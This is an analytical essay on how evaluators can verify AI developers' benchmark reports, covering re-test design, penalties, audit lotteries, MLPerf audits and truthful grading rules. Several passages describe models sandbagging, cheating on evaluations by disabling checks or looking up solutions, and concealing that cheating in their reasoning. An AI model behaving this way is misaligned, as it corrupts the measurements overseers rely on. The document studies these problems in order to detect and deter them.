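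A better approach is for the developer to state the prompt, temperature, scaffold version, answer length limit, host and treatment of failed requests, and for the evaluator to copy them. Those choices then affect both scores in the same way. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, announced draft guidance for consistent, reproducible testing. The missing settings that Reuel and colleagues counted show how far current practice is from this. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) reports that the repository's maintainers accept a result within 5% of the original, and often have to investigate larger gaps because the original authors left out settings. A tolerance of five points would miss about half of all scores falsified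 by five points.

Records of individual answers help to explain a gap that remains. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compared the official answers of three models on 14 benchmarks with fresh runs, question by question. On one benchmark, the official record for the model Pythia contained only blank answers, all marked zero, while the fresh run produced real answers and a low but positive score. The blank answers showed that a technical fault had caused the discrepancy, which the overall scores alone would not have shown.

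If the configuration is fixed, a developer that wants a low score could pick a weak scaffold, report the result accurately and pass every re-test. For dangerous abilities, the evaluator therefore needs to test the model twice, once with the developer's configuration to check whether the report is accurate, and once with the strongest configuration it can build to see what the model can do.

### Re-testing the wrong thing

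A perfect copy of the setup is no use if the developer supplies a different model. When METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it API access to the final model and to a version without the usual restrictions. Nothing suggests that these were the wrong models, but a tester who sees only the replies from a company's servers can't tell which model produced them. If the developer got a false 80% by testing a stronger model and connects the re-tester to that same model, the re-test will also give about 80%. Then *β* equals *α*, and no penalty can deter the lie.

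A model that underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, has the same effect on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer might train a model to sandbag, or a model might learn to do it without anyone intending it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built some models that sandbagged and some that did not, and a second team could not reliably tell them apart. Models that imitated a weaker model's answers were especially hard to catch from their output. Methods that examined a model's internal activity were more promising but also raised false alarms.

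Training worked better, and a single correct example of the task was enough to make an underperforming model show its full ability. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement does not prove that a model was underperforming deliberately. The evaluator can still use the higher score to decide which safeguards the model needs, without accusing anyone of deliberate underperformance. The experiment was small, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

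Models can also score too high by cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, define this as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the test implements it. CAISI searched its old test records and found models looking up published solutions online, switching off the checks in a program they were supposed to repair, and crashing a server by flooding it with data when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. On two public benchmarks, each kind of cheating produced successful solutions in 0.1% to 0.3% of the records, compared with 4.8% on CAISI's own version of a hacking test. These are minimum figures, and CAISI found many more failed attempts.

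An error of 0.3 points hardly affects a re-test, while one of 4.8 points is as large as the lie in the running example. Cheating by newer models can cause far larger discrepancies. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. It was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. A developer and a re-tester could honestly publish figures that differ by a factor of 20, so the fixed configuration has to include a rule for scoring cheating.

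To apply such a rule, the evaluator has to notice the cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that every model it examined tried to cheat at least sometimes. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, asking the model afterwards whether it had cheated was unreliable, and its written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI staff read the test records by hand before they publish a result. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that CAISI had too many records for that, so it used other models to search for suspicious ones and had people confirm the cases of successful cheating. Reviewing records is sensible, but it adds to the cost of every re-test and depends on the reviewers recognising tricks they may not have seen before.

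### Questions the developer has not seen

The obvious defence against tuning to the test is to ask new questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site but none of ten recent ones. They recommend keeping the questions secret while publishing what the test measures, how it works and the evidence that it is valid. NIST has long tested face recognition software on images that the vendors cannot see. In July 2026 it launched a similar programme for AI models, described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

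If the evaluator has to send secret questions to the developer's servers, the developer can record them. Truong and colleagues see this as a major difference from school exams, where candidates cannot memorise the whole paper. An evaluator can avoid the problem by running the model on its own machines. Otherwise, it should use each question only once.

New questions may also be harder than the old ones. If they lower scores by two points, a 500-question re-test flags 31% of honest reports instead of 5%. The evaluator can correct for this by giving both sets to several other models and subtracting their average drop in score, provided those models did not also train on the old set. Keeping questions secret also reduces trust, because outsiders cannot inspect them for mistakes or favouritism. The evaluator could limit this problem by publishing old questions once it has replaced them.

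Truong, Wang and colleagues make a more ambitious case for secrecy in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026). They model an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and a developer that may know others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer does best to train for those and neglect the rest. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private collection, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks the evaluator might ask. The closer the developer's guesses are to what society needs, the better the resulting model. The evaluator can therefore encourage work on tasks it has never thought of, as long as the developer believes they might come up.

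A score on one random task is mostly luck. If a model's scores vary from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the evaluator would need about 125 tasks to match the precision of the 500-question re-test. The developer learns something about the collection from each task the evaluator reveals. Truong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting harm that grows with *kt*/(*kt* + *N*), where the evaluator reveals *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds and *N* is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks, the limit reaches half its maximum after 50 rounds if the evaluator reveals 8 tasks a round, and by the 13th round if it reveals 32.

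The evaluator can recover by continually adding tasks in the areas it has neglected. In simulations of this approach based on a real question set, the harm rose at first and later declined. It is doubtful that evaluators could keep up. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known academic benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Their result also depends on developers' beliefs about the secret collection, which are hard to measure. I would use random private tasks to discourage narrow training, and a larger test of a fixed type to decide whether a particular number is false.

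### Tuning every model before the test

An evaluator can prepare every model for a test itself instead of trying to stop developers from doing so. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies a method called tune-before-test, in which the evaluator trains each model on the same practice examples before scoring it. Because practice has diminishing returns, extra training by the developer adds little to the score of a model that gets plenty of practice from the evaluator.

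They treat a leaderboard as a contest in which each developer can put effort into coaching its model. A developer will forgo extra coaching only if the effort needed to overtake the model above is at least as great as the value of the higher place. If this condition fails anywhere in the ranking, the contest has no stable outcome (no Nash equilibrium), because some developer always has a reason to change its effort. If all the models get enough of the same practice, overtaking becomes so hard that no developer finds extra coaching worthwhile, and the models rank in order of underlying ability.

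Chen and colleagues estimated the effect with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. When the models had no shared practice beforehand, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After every model had practiced for 3,000 steps, it took at least 384,668. The second number comes from extending a fitted curve to more than a hundred times the length of the actual training, so I trust the direction of the effect much more than the figure. The models all came from one family, the study used size as a stand-in for ability, and the theory leaves out chance variation in scores.

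In a re-test, the method would remove much of the advantage a developer gained by coaching its model from 75% to 80%, without anyone having to prove the coaching. It would help less if the model had memorised the actual test questions, because practice on other examples does not remove that advantage. It also changes the claim that the evaluator is checking. A customer who will use the model as sold may care more about its score without the extra practice. The evaluator also needs permission to train the model, which developers of closed models may refuse. The same permission would let the evaluator use the remedy for sandbagging.

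### Scoring by the worst version

A developer could create a false impression of safety by training its model to refuse the exact requests in a published safety test while still answering the same requests in other words. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, analyse a similar trick by online platforms, which might show users a harmful post in whichever wording an automatic detector rates as mild. They propose grouping the versions that mean the same thing and giving every version the worst score in its group, so that swapping one wording for another doesn't change the score.

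In Burnat and Davidson's main artificial example, a harmful item scores up to 0.95 for harm in its original form and as little as 0.10 in a disguised one. A platform whose average score may not exceed 0.15 can pass the ordinary audit while showing only harmful items. When the auditor uses the worst score in each group, harmful items make up 1.2% of what the platform shows. Burnat and Davidson prove that any milder rule either is vulnerable to swapping or sometimes rates an item below its own measured score.

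The protection covers only the wordings the auditor thought to include, and it fails if a group mixes harmful and harmless items. If applied to language models, it would also magnify random errors. If a model wrongly answers each version of a dangerous request 10% of the time, independently, it will answer at least one of five versions 41% of the time. That may be the right figure for a regulator worried about persistent attackers. But unless the developer reports under the same rule, with the same number of versions, an honest report of 10% will look false.

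### Proving which model ran

None of these methods helps if the developer can swap the model. Arena's written confirmation makes a swap a clear breach of the rules, but somebody still has to detect it. If the evaluator can download the model, a hash commitment is enough to detect a swap. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same one. The developer publishes the model file's fingerprint along with its report, and the evaluator later computes the fingerprint of the file it receives. If the two fingerprints match, the files are identical. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the model, so the developer can publish it long before handing over the file, or without ever releasing the model publicly.

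The evaluator can use the same method to reassure developers. If it publishes a fingerprint of its secret questions before it sees the reports, it can later reveal the questions and show that it did not choose them to make a particular model fail.

A fingerprint alone cannot show which file a remote server is using, so the evaluator would also need attested hardware. The chips in this hardware measure the software and data loaded onto them and sign the result with a secret key installed by the manufacturer. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the fingerprint in the signed result with the one in the report. It also has to make sure that its questions go to that machine, and that the signed result covers the hidden instructions and filters around the model as well as the model file. Even then, the evaluator is relying on the manufacturer and on the key staying secret. Researchers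 with physical access to the machine have broken several such systems, and a developer that runs its own servers has that access.

Without such hardware, the evaluator can check the answers for signs that the model was swapped. Epoch says some methods can detect a model that a host has compressed to save money, and perhaps some faults in how the host runs it. But these methods require a correct copy of the model on the tester's own machine, knowledge of the host's software, and control over the random numbers used to generate the answers, which not every host allows. An evaluator with its own copy could run the re-test on that instead. For closed models, the most practical safeguard may be to buy access as an ordinary customer and repeat part of the re-test without telling the developer. If the two sets of results differ by more than chance would explain, the model tested was probably not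 the one on sale.

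## Choosing which reports to re-test

In the earlier example, the penalty is $50m and the re-test is imperfect (*β* = 0.8, *α* = 0.05), so the evaluator has to re-test 27% of reports to deter a lie worth $10m. That figure assumes the evaluator is equally likely to pick any report. It could instead concentrate on the most impressive results, or on those that look wrong.

### A lottery, high claims or suspicion

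In a uniform lottery, nothing a developer writes in its report affects the chance of a re-test. A lottery also shows how common false reports are, because the re-tested reports are a random sample of all reports. But it is as likely to pick an obscure model as one customers rely on.

Suppose the evaluator re-tests 27% of the reports in the top half of a coding leaderboard and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 reports, it re-tests about 185 instead of 267. A $10m lie that lifts a model into the top half still doesn't pay. A lie that leaves the model in the bottom half is punished less often, so the evaluator deters it only if it is worth less than about $3.75m. That may be enough if few people look that far down the leaderboard. Honest developers in the top half pay about $0.42m more in mistaken fines, on average, than those in the bottom half. This could tempt a developer to understate its score,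 but only if the higher score was worth less than that to it.

The same rule fails on a test of dangerous abilities, where the developer wants a low score. If the developer reports 60% for a model that scores 75% on weapons knowledge, it may avoid expensive safeguards and also lower its chance of a re-test from 27% to 10%. Lying then costs it only $3.3m more than honesty on average, and it gains $10m. The evaluator would do better to re-test low scores more often, especially those that are low for the model's size or compared with its results on related tests.

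Re-testing on suspicion, where the evaluator re-tests reports that show warning signs, can be far more efficient than a lottery. Suppose the signs appear in 60% of false reports and 10% of honest ones. If all 1,000 reports are honest, the evaluator re-tests about 100, yet a false report would have a 60% chance of being re-tested. This deters lies worth up to $24m, whereas a lottery with 100 re-tests deters lies worth up to $3.75m. The advantage lasts only while developers cannot control the signs. For instance, if an evaluator looks for sudden jumps in score, a developer can avoid them by exaggerating a little with each release. A developer that keeps every sign out of its reports will never be re-tested, however large its lies.

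Complaints from users are harder for a developer to control, and they led to the second test of Llama 4 Maverick. But users complain mostly about famous models, and they can't complain about tests of dangerous abilities if they never see those tests. An evaluator can choose most of its re-tests based on suspicion and the rest at random, but it still has to work out how many random re-tests it needs.

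### Why checking high reports can reward silence

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer to a related problem. A language model answers a question and then rates how much each part of the input influenced its answer. In a hiring question, the parts might include each candidate's race, experience and punctuality. Each rating is a number, *p*, from 0 (no influence) to 1 (decisive). A part's true influence, Δ, is the probability that replacing it with something else changes the answer.

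The checker can afford to check only some parts. For each one, it makes *n* replacements, three in most of the experiments, and counts how often the answer changes. It then deducts the square of the gap between this estimate and the model's number. On average, the deduction for a checked part is

(*p* − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/*n*.

Honest reporting makes the first term zero. The model still incurs the second term, which comes from chance variation in the estimate and resembles the mistaken fines that honest developers pay. If the checker picks parts by a lottery with fixed odds, the second term is the same whatever the model reports, so honest reporting is the model's best strategy.

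Under proportional auditing, the chance that a part is checked is proportional to its reported number, so a part reported as 0 is never checked. Suppose two of five parts each have an influence of 2/3, and the checker can check one part. An honest model loses 0.074 on average. A model that reports that nothing influenced its answer loses nothing, because no part is checked. Under the deduction formula, telling the truth is still the best choice for any part that is checked, but the model does better by avoiding checks altogether.

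A bonus for each reported part that gets checked creates the opposite problem. The model can gain by claiming that irrelevant parts mattered, as long as the bonus exceeds the average deduction.

The remedy is to set aside a fraction *f* of the checks for a lottery in which every part has the same chance. With *m* parts and *k* checks, the chance of checking part *j* becomes

*f* *k*/*m* + (1 − *f*) *k* *p*ⱼ/Σ*p*.

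A silent model now risks a check on the parts it hides, where it would lose much more than an honest model. In the example with two influential parts, honesty beats complete silence once the lottery accounts for more than 29% of the checks. If both parts had an influence of 0.9, the estimates would be less noisy and 8.5% would be enough.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by calculating the highest-scoring reports for 4,000 answers. Under proportional auditing, a model that maximised its score would report 63.1% of parts truthfully and set the rest to zero. The 63.1% overstates how well the rule worked. When the checker added a bonus, the model inflated exactly the same share of parts, which suggests that these parts had no influence and that, under proportional auditing, the model had hidden almost all the parts that did. A pure lottery made every report truthful, and a 10% lottery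 made about 98% of them truthful. Two other scoring formulas gave similar results, so the problem comes from how the checker chooses what to check.

The 10% figure may not hold in other settings. It probably worked so well because most parts either decided the answer or had no effect, so there was little noise. An evaluator whose re-tests often flag honest reports would need a larger lottery, as the 29% example shows. The theory also assumes that a checker who receives a report of all zeros doesn't use its budget, but a real evaluator would probably use it for something else.

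Zhang and colleagues gave the choice to five commercial language models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. When told the expected reward for each option, the models nearly always chose silence under proportional auditing and honesty under the lottery, which shows little more than an ability to pick the largest number from a list. They adapted much less when they had to work out the rewards from a description of the rule. Over repeated rounds with feedback, their choices moved in the predicted direction. Developers have more time to decide and more money at stake, so their behaviour may be closer to the calculated optimum than the models' was.

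In the study, a high report earns nothing in itself, so even a small loss from noise makes staying silent attractive. But a developer usually profits from a high score on a coding test, and that profit outweighs the loss. On tests of dangerous abilities, a low report is both more profitable and less likely to be re-tested, so a lottery matters most there.

### Many short re-tests or a few long ones

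An evaluator also has to decide how thoroughly to check each report it picks. Suppose it receives five reports and can ask 500 questions in all. It wants to deter the $10m lie of claiming 80% for a model that scores 75%, and it keeps the false alarm rate at 5%.

| Reports re-tested | Questions each | *s*(*β* − *α*) | Penalty needed | Average fines per honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 100 | 0.31 | $33m | $1.63m |
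| Two | 250 | 0.23 | $44m | $0.88m |
| One | 500 | 0.16 | $62m | $0.62m |

For a given penalty, re-testing all five reports deters false reporting the most. A single long re-test needs a penalty 1.9 times as large to deter as much, but honest developers then pay about 60% less in mistaken fines. Their chance of being re-tested falls from 100% to 20%, which more than offsets the larger penalty.

So the evaluator should re-test a few reports thoroughly if it can collect large penalties, and more reports less thoroughly if it cannot. If penalties are capped at $50m, the single long re-test would deter only lies worth up to $8m. Two re-tests of 250 questions would deter lies worth up to $11m, and would cost honest developers much less than five short ones. The fixed costs of each re-test, such as copying the developer's setup and reading the records for cheating, are another reason to run fewer,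 longer re-tests.

The evaluator can do better by not fixing the length of a re-test in advance. Suppose it asks 100 questions, stops if the model scores at least the reported 80%, and otherwise continues to 500. About half of honest reports pass at the first stage, so a re-test takes 300 questions on average and the evaluator can check one report in three. It catches 78% of the false reports it re-tests and flags 4% of the honest ones. The necessary penalty falls to $41m, and honest developers pay $0.58m on average, slightly less than with the single long re-test.

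### Why an evaluator may stop checking

So far the evaluator has announced what share of reports it would re-test and kept to it. But if the announcement works, every report is honest and each re-test costs money without catching anyone, so the evaluator has a reason to stop. Once developers realise it has stopped, they have a reason to lie, and re-testing becomes worthwhile again.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. Let *C* be the cost of a re-test, *V* the value to the evaluator of catching a false report, and *q* the share of reports that are false. Leaving aside the harm done by false alarms, a re-test is worth its cost when *qβV* is greater than *C*. As before, a lie pays when *G* is greater than *s*(*β* − *α*)*F*. If either side's best choice were certain, the other could exploit it, so the only stable outcome is one in which both sides are indifferent and choose partly at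 random:

*s* = *G*/[(*β* − *α*)*F*] and *q* = *C*/(*βV*).

The first equation gives the same re-test share as in the earlier examples. The second gives the share of false reports at which the evaluator is indifferent between re-testing and saving its money.

Suppose a re-test costs $50,000 and catching a false report is worth $1m to the evaluator. With the usual $10m gain and $50m penalty, the evaluator re-tests 27% of reports, and 6.25% of reports are false. Out of 1,000 reports, about 62 are false and the evaluator catches 13 of them.

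Doubling the penalty to $100m lowers the re-test share to 13%, but *F* does not appear in the second equation, so there are still about 62 false reports. The evaluator catches only about 7 of them. It spends less on re-tests, but customers are no better informed. To reduce lying, the evaluator has to make re-tests cheaper or more accurate, or care more about their results. For example, halving the cost of a re-test halves the share of false reports.

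If the evaluator kept the fines, it would have a strong but bad reason to re-test. At a 5% false alarm rate, it would collect an average of $2.5m from each re-test of an honest report, fifty times the cost of the re-test.

Laboratory experiments support only part of this theory. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two experiments in which some participants could commit an offence and others could pay to inspect them. Heavier punishments led to fewer inspections, as the theory predicts, but also to fewer offences, which it does not predict. Rauhut and Junker used computer simulations to argue that people learn and reason too imperfectly to reach the theoretical outcome. If developers behave the same way, a higher penalty would reduce lying somewhat, but the evaluator would still be tempted to check less,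 which would undo part of the benefit.

If the evaluator could bind itself to re-test slightly more than 27% of reports, whatever happened, no developer would gain by lying. It would spend about $13m on re-tests, the same as in the inspection game, but the number of false reports would fall from 62 to zero.

The evaluator can bind itself with a public lottery. It numbers the reports, announces how many it will re-test, and picks them with a random number that nobody can know in advance, such as the result of the next national lottery draw. Anyone can then work out which reports it should have re-tested and ask for the results. A published quota, such as 270 re-tests a year, is simpler but easier to evade. The evaluator could meet it by asking only a few questions in each re-test, so it also has to publish how many questions it asks. And if developers can see that it has used up the quota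 by October, they can lie safely until January. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing from each batch of reports after the deadline.

The evaluator can also pay an independent tester in advance for a fixed number of re-tests. Skipping one then saves no money, so the evaluator has no reason to stop re-testing when all the reports are honest.

### How MLPerf selects results for audit

The AI industry already has a lottery of this kind, though for computers instead of models. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast hardware and its software can train or run standard AI models. Its benchmark for running models, called inference, introduced random third-party audits in its October 2020 round. In that round, 23 organisations took part and there were more than 1,200 results, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *MLPerf Inference v0.7 Results*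 (2020).

MLCommons's rules for the inference benchmark have allowed up to two audits a round. One is random, and the committee that reviews the results may choose the other, so it can pick a result it finds suspicious. The random draw first picks a company and then one of its systems. A company that enters 40 systems is therefore no more likely to be drawn than a company that enters one, and each of its systems is much less likely to be audited. If all 23 organisations had been eligible in 2020, each would have had about a 4% chance in the random draw. At that rate, it would take a penalty of $230m to deter a company from a lie that would gain it $10m, even if an audit always detected the lie.

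MLPerf uses other checks besides audits. A 2024 version of its general submission rules requires companies to submit their code and logs, and to review at least one rival's submission. Rivals have a commercial reason to look for faults, so they are less likely than a public evaluator to lose interest when everyone seems honest. Companies must also run compliance tests on most entries in the closed division, where the rules are strictest. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes two early checks. One records a random sample of the system's answers during the speed test, to check that it is not gaining speed by answering badly. The other replaces the standard data, to expose a system that reuses stored answers.

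The consequences of failure are mild. If the committee upholds an objection, the company can correct its entry. If the correction is inadequate, the committee can ask the company to withdraw the entry or move it to the open division, which has looser rules. The committee may also waive faults that change performance by less than 2%. Companies can withdraw results shortly before publication, and the committee's deliberations are confidential, so the public may never learn that a company broke the rules. The general rules include no fine. A company that gets caught therefore loses *G* and little else, which deters lying only if checks are almost certain to happen and to catch the lie. The reviews by rivals come much closer to that certainty than the lottery does.

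The timing of re-tests also matters. Audit results are due about a week after submission, before MLPerf publishes anything, so a company that fails has had no publicity from its result. But for "preview" entries, which use hardware not yet on sale, the company has to match the result later with a product that customers can get, or MLPerf marks the earlier result as invalid. In a GitHub discussion, *Allowing Software Preview Submissions*, one commenter called this "a limited disincentive" because by then the last round is "old news".

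In MLPerf's benchmark for phones, independent auditors check every result rather than a random sample, according to *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020). They reset the phone to its factory state, install the maker's version of the test app and measure speed and accuracy again. A result is valid if the auditors' result is within 5% of it. Checking every result is practical because the phones are on sale and each test is short. These conditions rarely hold for tests on the largest AI models.

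### A proposal to re-run 2% of submissions

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI, and Multimodal Systems* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that independent evaluators re-run a random sample of 2% of submissions. The sample would include every participating organisation at least once per cycle, and the remaining re-runs would go mostly to submissions with scores close to a safety cut-off. For example, a system gets the lowest safety grade if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe, so a submission reporting 19% would be more likely to be re-run.

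Suppose ten organisations each submit 100 results, and the evaluators make 20 re-runs, one for each organisation and ten for scores near a cut-off. An organisation that falsifies half its results has at least a 50% chance that its guaranteed re-run will check a false one. An organisation that falsifies a single result, far from any cut-off, has about a 1% chance. With the usual imperfect re-test, deterring a $10m lie at that rate would take a penalty of $1.3bn. The proposal sets no penalty. Instead, a governing body settles disputed results on the evidence and records the outcome. The sampling rule also fails if organisations submit fewer than 50 results each on average, because re-running 2% of the results is then not enough to cover every organisation.

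Extra re-runs for scores near a cut-off make sense, because a small lie there can change a decision. But as with proportional auditing, a developer can escape them by telling a larger lie. If its system takes unsafe actions 25% of the time, it could report 5% instead of 19%. The guaranteed re-run for each organisation acts as the lottery that Zhang and colleagues recommend, but it gives each report only a 1% chance of being chosen. The evaluators could improve the odds of catching a false report by choosing the extra re-runs partly on information the developer does not supply, such as incidents after release.

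Raza and colleagues would flag a report if the re-run score falls outside the report's confidence interval. That tolerance is too generous, because the re-run repeats the original tasks, settings and random seeds, while the interval also allows for chance in the choice of questions. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the interval extends about 3.5 points either way, so a developer could usually add three points to its score without being flagged.

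## Grading rules that make honest reports pay

In the protocol so far, the evaluator either accepts a report or punishes it, and a developer that passes gets whatever the reported score is worth. The evaluator could instead set the reward for each report so that a developer does best by reporting its true score. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, work out how few re-tests such a scheme needs. Their paper is about students who mark their own home exams, and about audits of things like income and recycling. It does not discuss AI developers.

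### The self-marked exam

Each student has a true score, *t*, between 0 and 1, and reports a score, *r*. The teacher can call some students in to take the exam again under supervision, which gives a result, *x*. Every student then gets a grade based on the report and, if there was a re-test, on its result. Students want the highest grade they can get. The teacher wants each grade to equal the true score, subject to three requirements:

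- Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that no false report earns a student a higher grade on average, whatever the other students do.
- An honest student never gets a grade below *t*, even if others lie.
- No grade is below −*ξ*, where *ξ* is the largest fine allowed. If *ξ* is 0, a student who cheats can only lose the grade, which is the strictest form of limited liability.

The teacher could meet these requirements by re-testing everyone, which takes a lot of work, or by giving everyone a grade of 1, which makes the grades uninformative. Meir and colleagues look for rules between these extremes that need few re-tests and have little grading bias, the gap between the grade an honest student can expect and the true score. Because of the second requirement above, any bias is in the student's favour.

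Applying this to AI means assuming that a developer knows its model's true score and cares only about its average grade. Each extra point also has to be worth the same to the developer, which is rarely true on a leaderboard. Above all, customers have to go by the grade. If a developer can advertise its own figure of 90% whatever grade it receives, the grade has little influence on what it reports. (On a test of dangerous abilities, where developers want low scores, the evaluator can apply the same rules to 1 − *t*.)

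In the earlier example, each percentage point was worth $2m, so the whole scale from 0 to 1 is worth $200m. This means *ξ* = 1 is a fine of $200m on top of losing the grade, and *ξ* = 0.25 is a fine of $50m.

### A cutoff for exact re-tests

Suppose first that a re-test reveals *t* exactly. The evaluator chooses a cutoff, *γ*, and gives every developer that reports *γ* or less a grade of *γ* without a re-test. It re-tests a higher report with probability

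*s*(*r*) = (*r* − *γ*)/(*r* + *ξ*).

If the re-test confirms the report, or there is no re-test, the grade is *r*. If the re-test contradicts the report, the grade is −*ξ*.

With a cutoff of 0.5, the evaluator re-tests a report of 0.9 with probability 0.4/0.9, or 44%, when *ξ* is 0. When *ξ* is 1, the probability is 0.4/1.9, or 21%. A developer that falsely reports any score above the cutoff gets *r* if it escapes a re-test and −*ξ* if it does not, so on average it earns

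(1 − *s*)*r* − *sξ* = *r* − *s*(*r* + *ξ*) = *r* − (*r* − *γ*) = *γ*.

Every lie above the cutoff therefore earns exactly *γ*, and an honest developer earns *γ* or *t*, whichever is higher. This is the deterrence condition from earlier with a different penalty for each report. A developer that could have had *γ* without lying stands to gain *r* − *γ* by lying and to lose *r* + *ξ* if caught.

The evaluator can't tell in advance whether a report of 0.8 comes from a model that scores 0.75 or one that scores 0.1, so it has to re-test often enough to deter both lies. As a result, the rule may seem harsh on small lies. A developer whose model scores 0.75 earns 0.75 by reporting that score, but only 0.5 on average by claiming 0.8.

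The rule is inaccurate only for weak models, since a model that scores 0.3 gets a grade of 0.5. A higher cutoff saves re-tests but gives more models an inflated grade. If true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the trade-off looks like this:

| Cutoff (*γ*) | Average grading bias | Re-tests, *ξ* = 0 | Re-tests, *ξ* = 1 | Re-tests, *ξ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 48% | 19% | 7% |
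| 0.5 | 0.125 | 15% | 7% | 3% |

An evaluator that cannot fine anyone has to accept some bias or re-test nearly everyone. A fine lets it reduce both.

The rule has a weak spot below the cutoff, where lying can pay as well as honesty. A developer whose model scores 0.3 earns 0.5 whether it reports 0.3 or 0.9. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies what happens if people in this position choose whichever option is worst for the auditor. The auditor in that paper wants the most value for its money, whether or not everyone is honest, but the paper arrives at the same kind of formula. The chance of an audit is the payment minus what a liar should be left with, divided by the penalty, so every lie the auditor wants to equalise earns the same amount. The paper also shows that an exactly optimal rule may not exist when ties matter, because the auditor can always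 do a little better by moving closer to the tie without reaching it. In practice, the evaluator can re-test slightly more than the formula requires. If it re-tests 45% of reports of 0.9 instead of 44.4%, a liar gets 0.495 on average, so the developer of the weak model does better by telling the truth.

### Why no rule does better

Meir and colleagues prove that, when re-tests are exact, for any rule that meets the three requirements, some cutoff rule does at least as well on both re-tests and bias. They start with any such rule and raise the penalty for every detected lie to the maximum. Honest developers are never penalized, so their grades stay the same, and lying becomes no more attractive.

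Let *γ* now be the most that any liar can earn on average. It is the same for every liar because a detected lie earns −*ξ* however weak the model is. An honest report must earn at least as much as a lie, so even the weakest model must get at least *γ*. This creates at least as much bias as a cutoff rule with the same *γ*.

The number of re-tests follows from the second requirement. An honest developer that reports *r* and escapes a re-test must get at least *r*, so a liar that reports *r* and escapes also gets at least *r*. The liar's average earnings are at least (1 − *s*)*r* − *sξ*, which cannot exceed *γ*. Rearranging gives *s* ≥ (*r* − *γ*)/(*r* + *ξ*), and the right-hand side is the cutoff rule's re-test probability. The original rule therefore needs at least as many re-tests.

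If some models really score zero and there are no fines, an evaluator can therefore remove all bias only by re-testing everyone. Fewer re-tests are enough if every model scores above some minimum. In an example based on American income tax in 2013, Meir and colleagues treat a grade of 1 as paying no tax and set *ξ* to 0. Nobody's tax rate was high enough to give a grade below 0.6, so a cutoff of 0.6 causes no bias, and the authorities need to audit only 30% of people. Raising the cutoff to 0.75 adds an average bias of 0.003 and lowers the audits to 14.6%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, an evaluator could similarly set the cutoff at 0.25, the score a model would get by guessing, but without fines it would still have to re-test 72% of the reports of 0.9.

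The rule also works better when scores are bunched together. Meir and colleagues calculate from the published distribution of 2022 scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, that a teacher who could not fine anyone could keep the average bias below 5% of the grade by re-testing 20% of students. They did not test this with actual students.

To choose the cutoff well, an evaluator needs to know roughly how true scores are distributed. If it doesn't know this, it can calculate each developer's cutoff from the other developers' reports. A developer cannot change its own cutoff by lying, so honesty remains its best strategy. With *n* developers, the average bias exceeds the target by at most 1/*n*, or one percentage point for 100 developers. The evaluator needs no more re-tests than if it had known the distribution.

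### Why noise breaks the rule

In practice, re-test scores vary by chance. A model with a true score of 80% answers exactly 400 out of 500 questions correctly only about 4% of the time, so a rule that punishes every difference would punish nearly every honest developer who is re-tested. If the rule allows for chance differences, some honest developers still fail, and all of them have a reason to add a point or two to their reported scores, because the addition will probably go unpunished.

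Meir and colleagues therefore relax the second requirement. An honest developer that isn't re-tested still gets at least its true score *t*, but one that is re-tested may get less, provided its grade averages at least *t* across the two cases. They assume nothing about the noise except that re-test results average *t*.

Their solution uses a proper scoring rule, a tool from weather forecasting. A forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong if it stays dry, but a payment formula can still reward honesty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a formula proper if forecasters earn the most on average by stating what they really believe, and strictly proper if any other forecast earns less. They trace the idea back at least to 1952. For a score between 0 and 1, one such formula pays 2*rx* − *r*². Since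 *x* averages *t*, the average payment is

2*rt* − *r*² = *t*² − (*r* − *t*)².

The developer loses the square of its exaggeration, so it earns most by reporting *t*. The evaluator can apply this formula without deciding whether the report was false.

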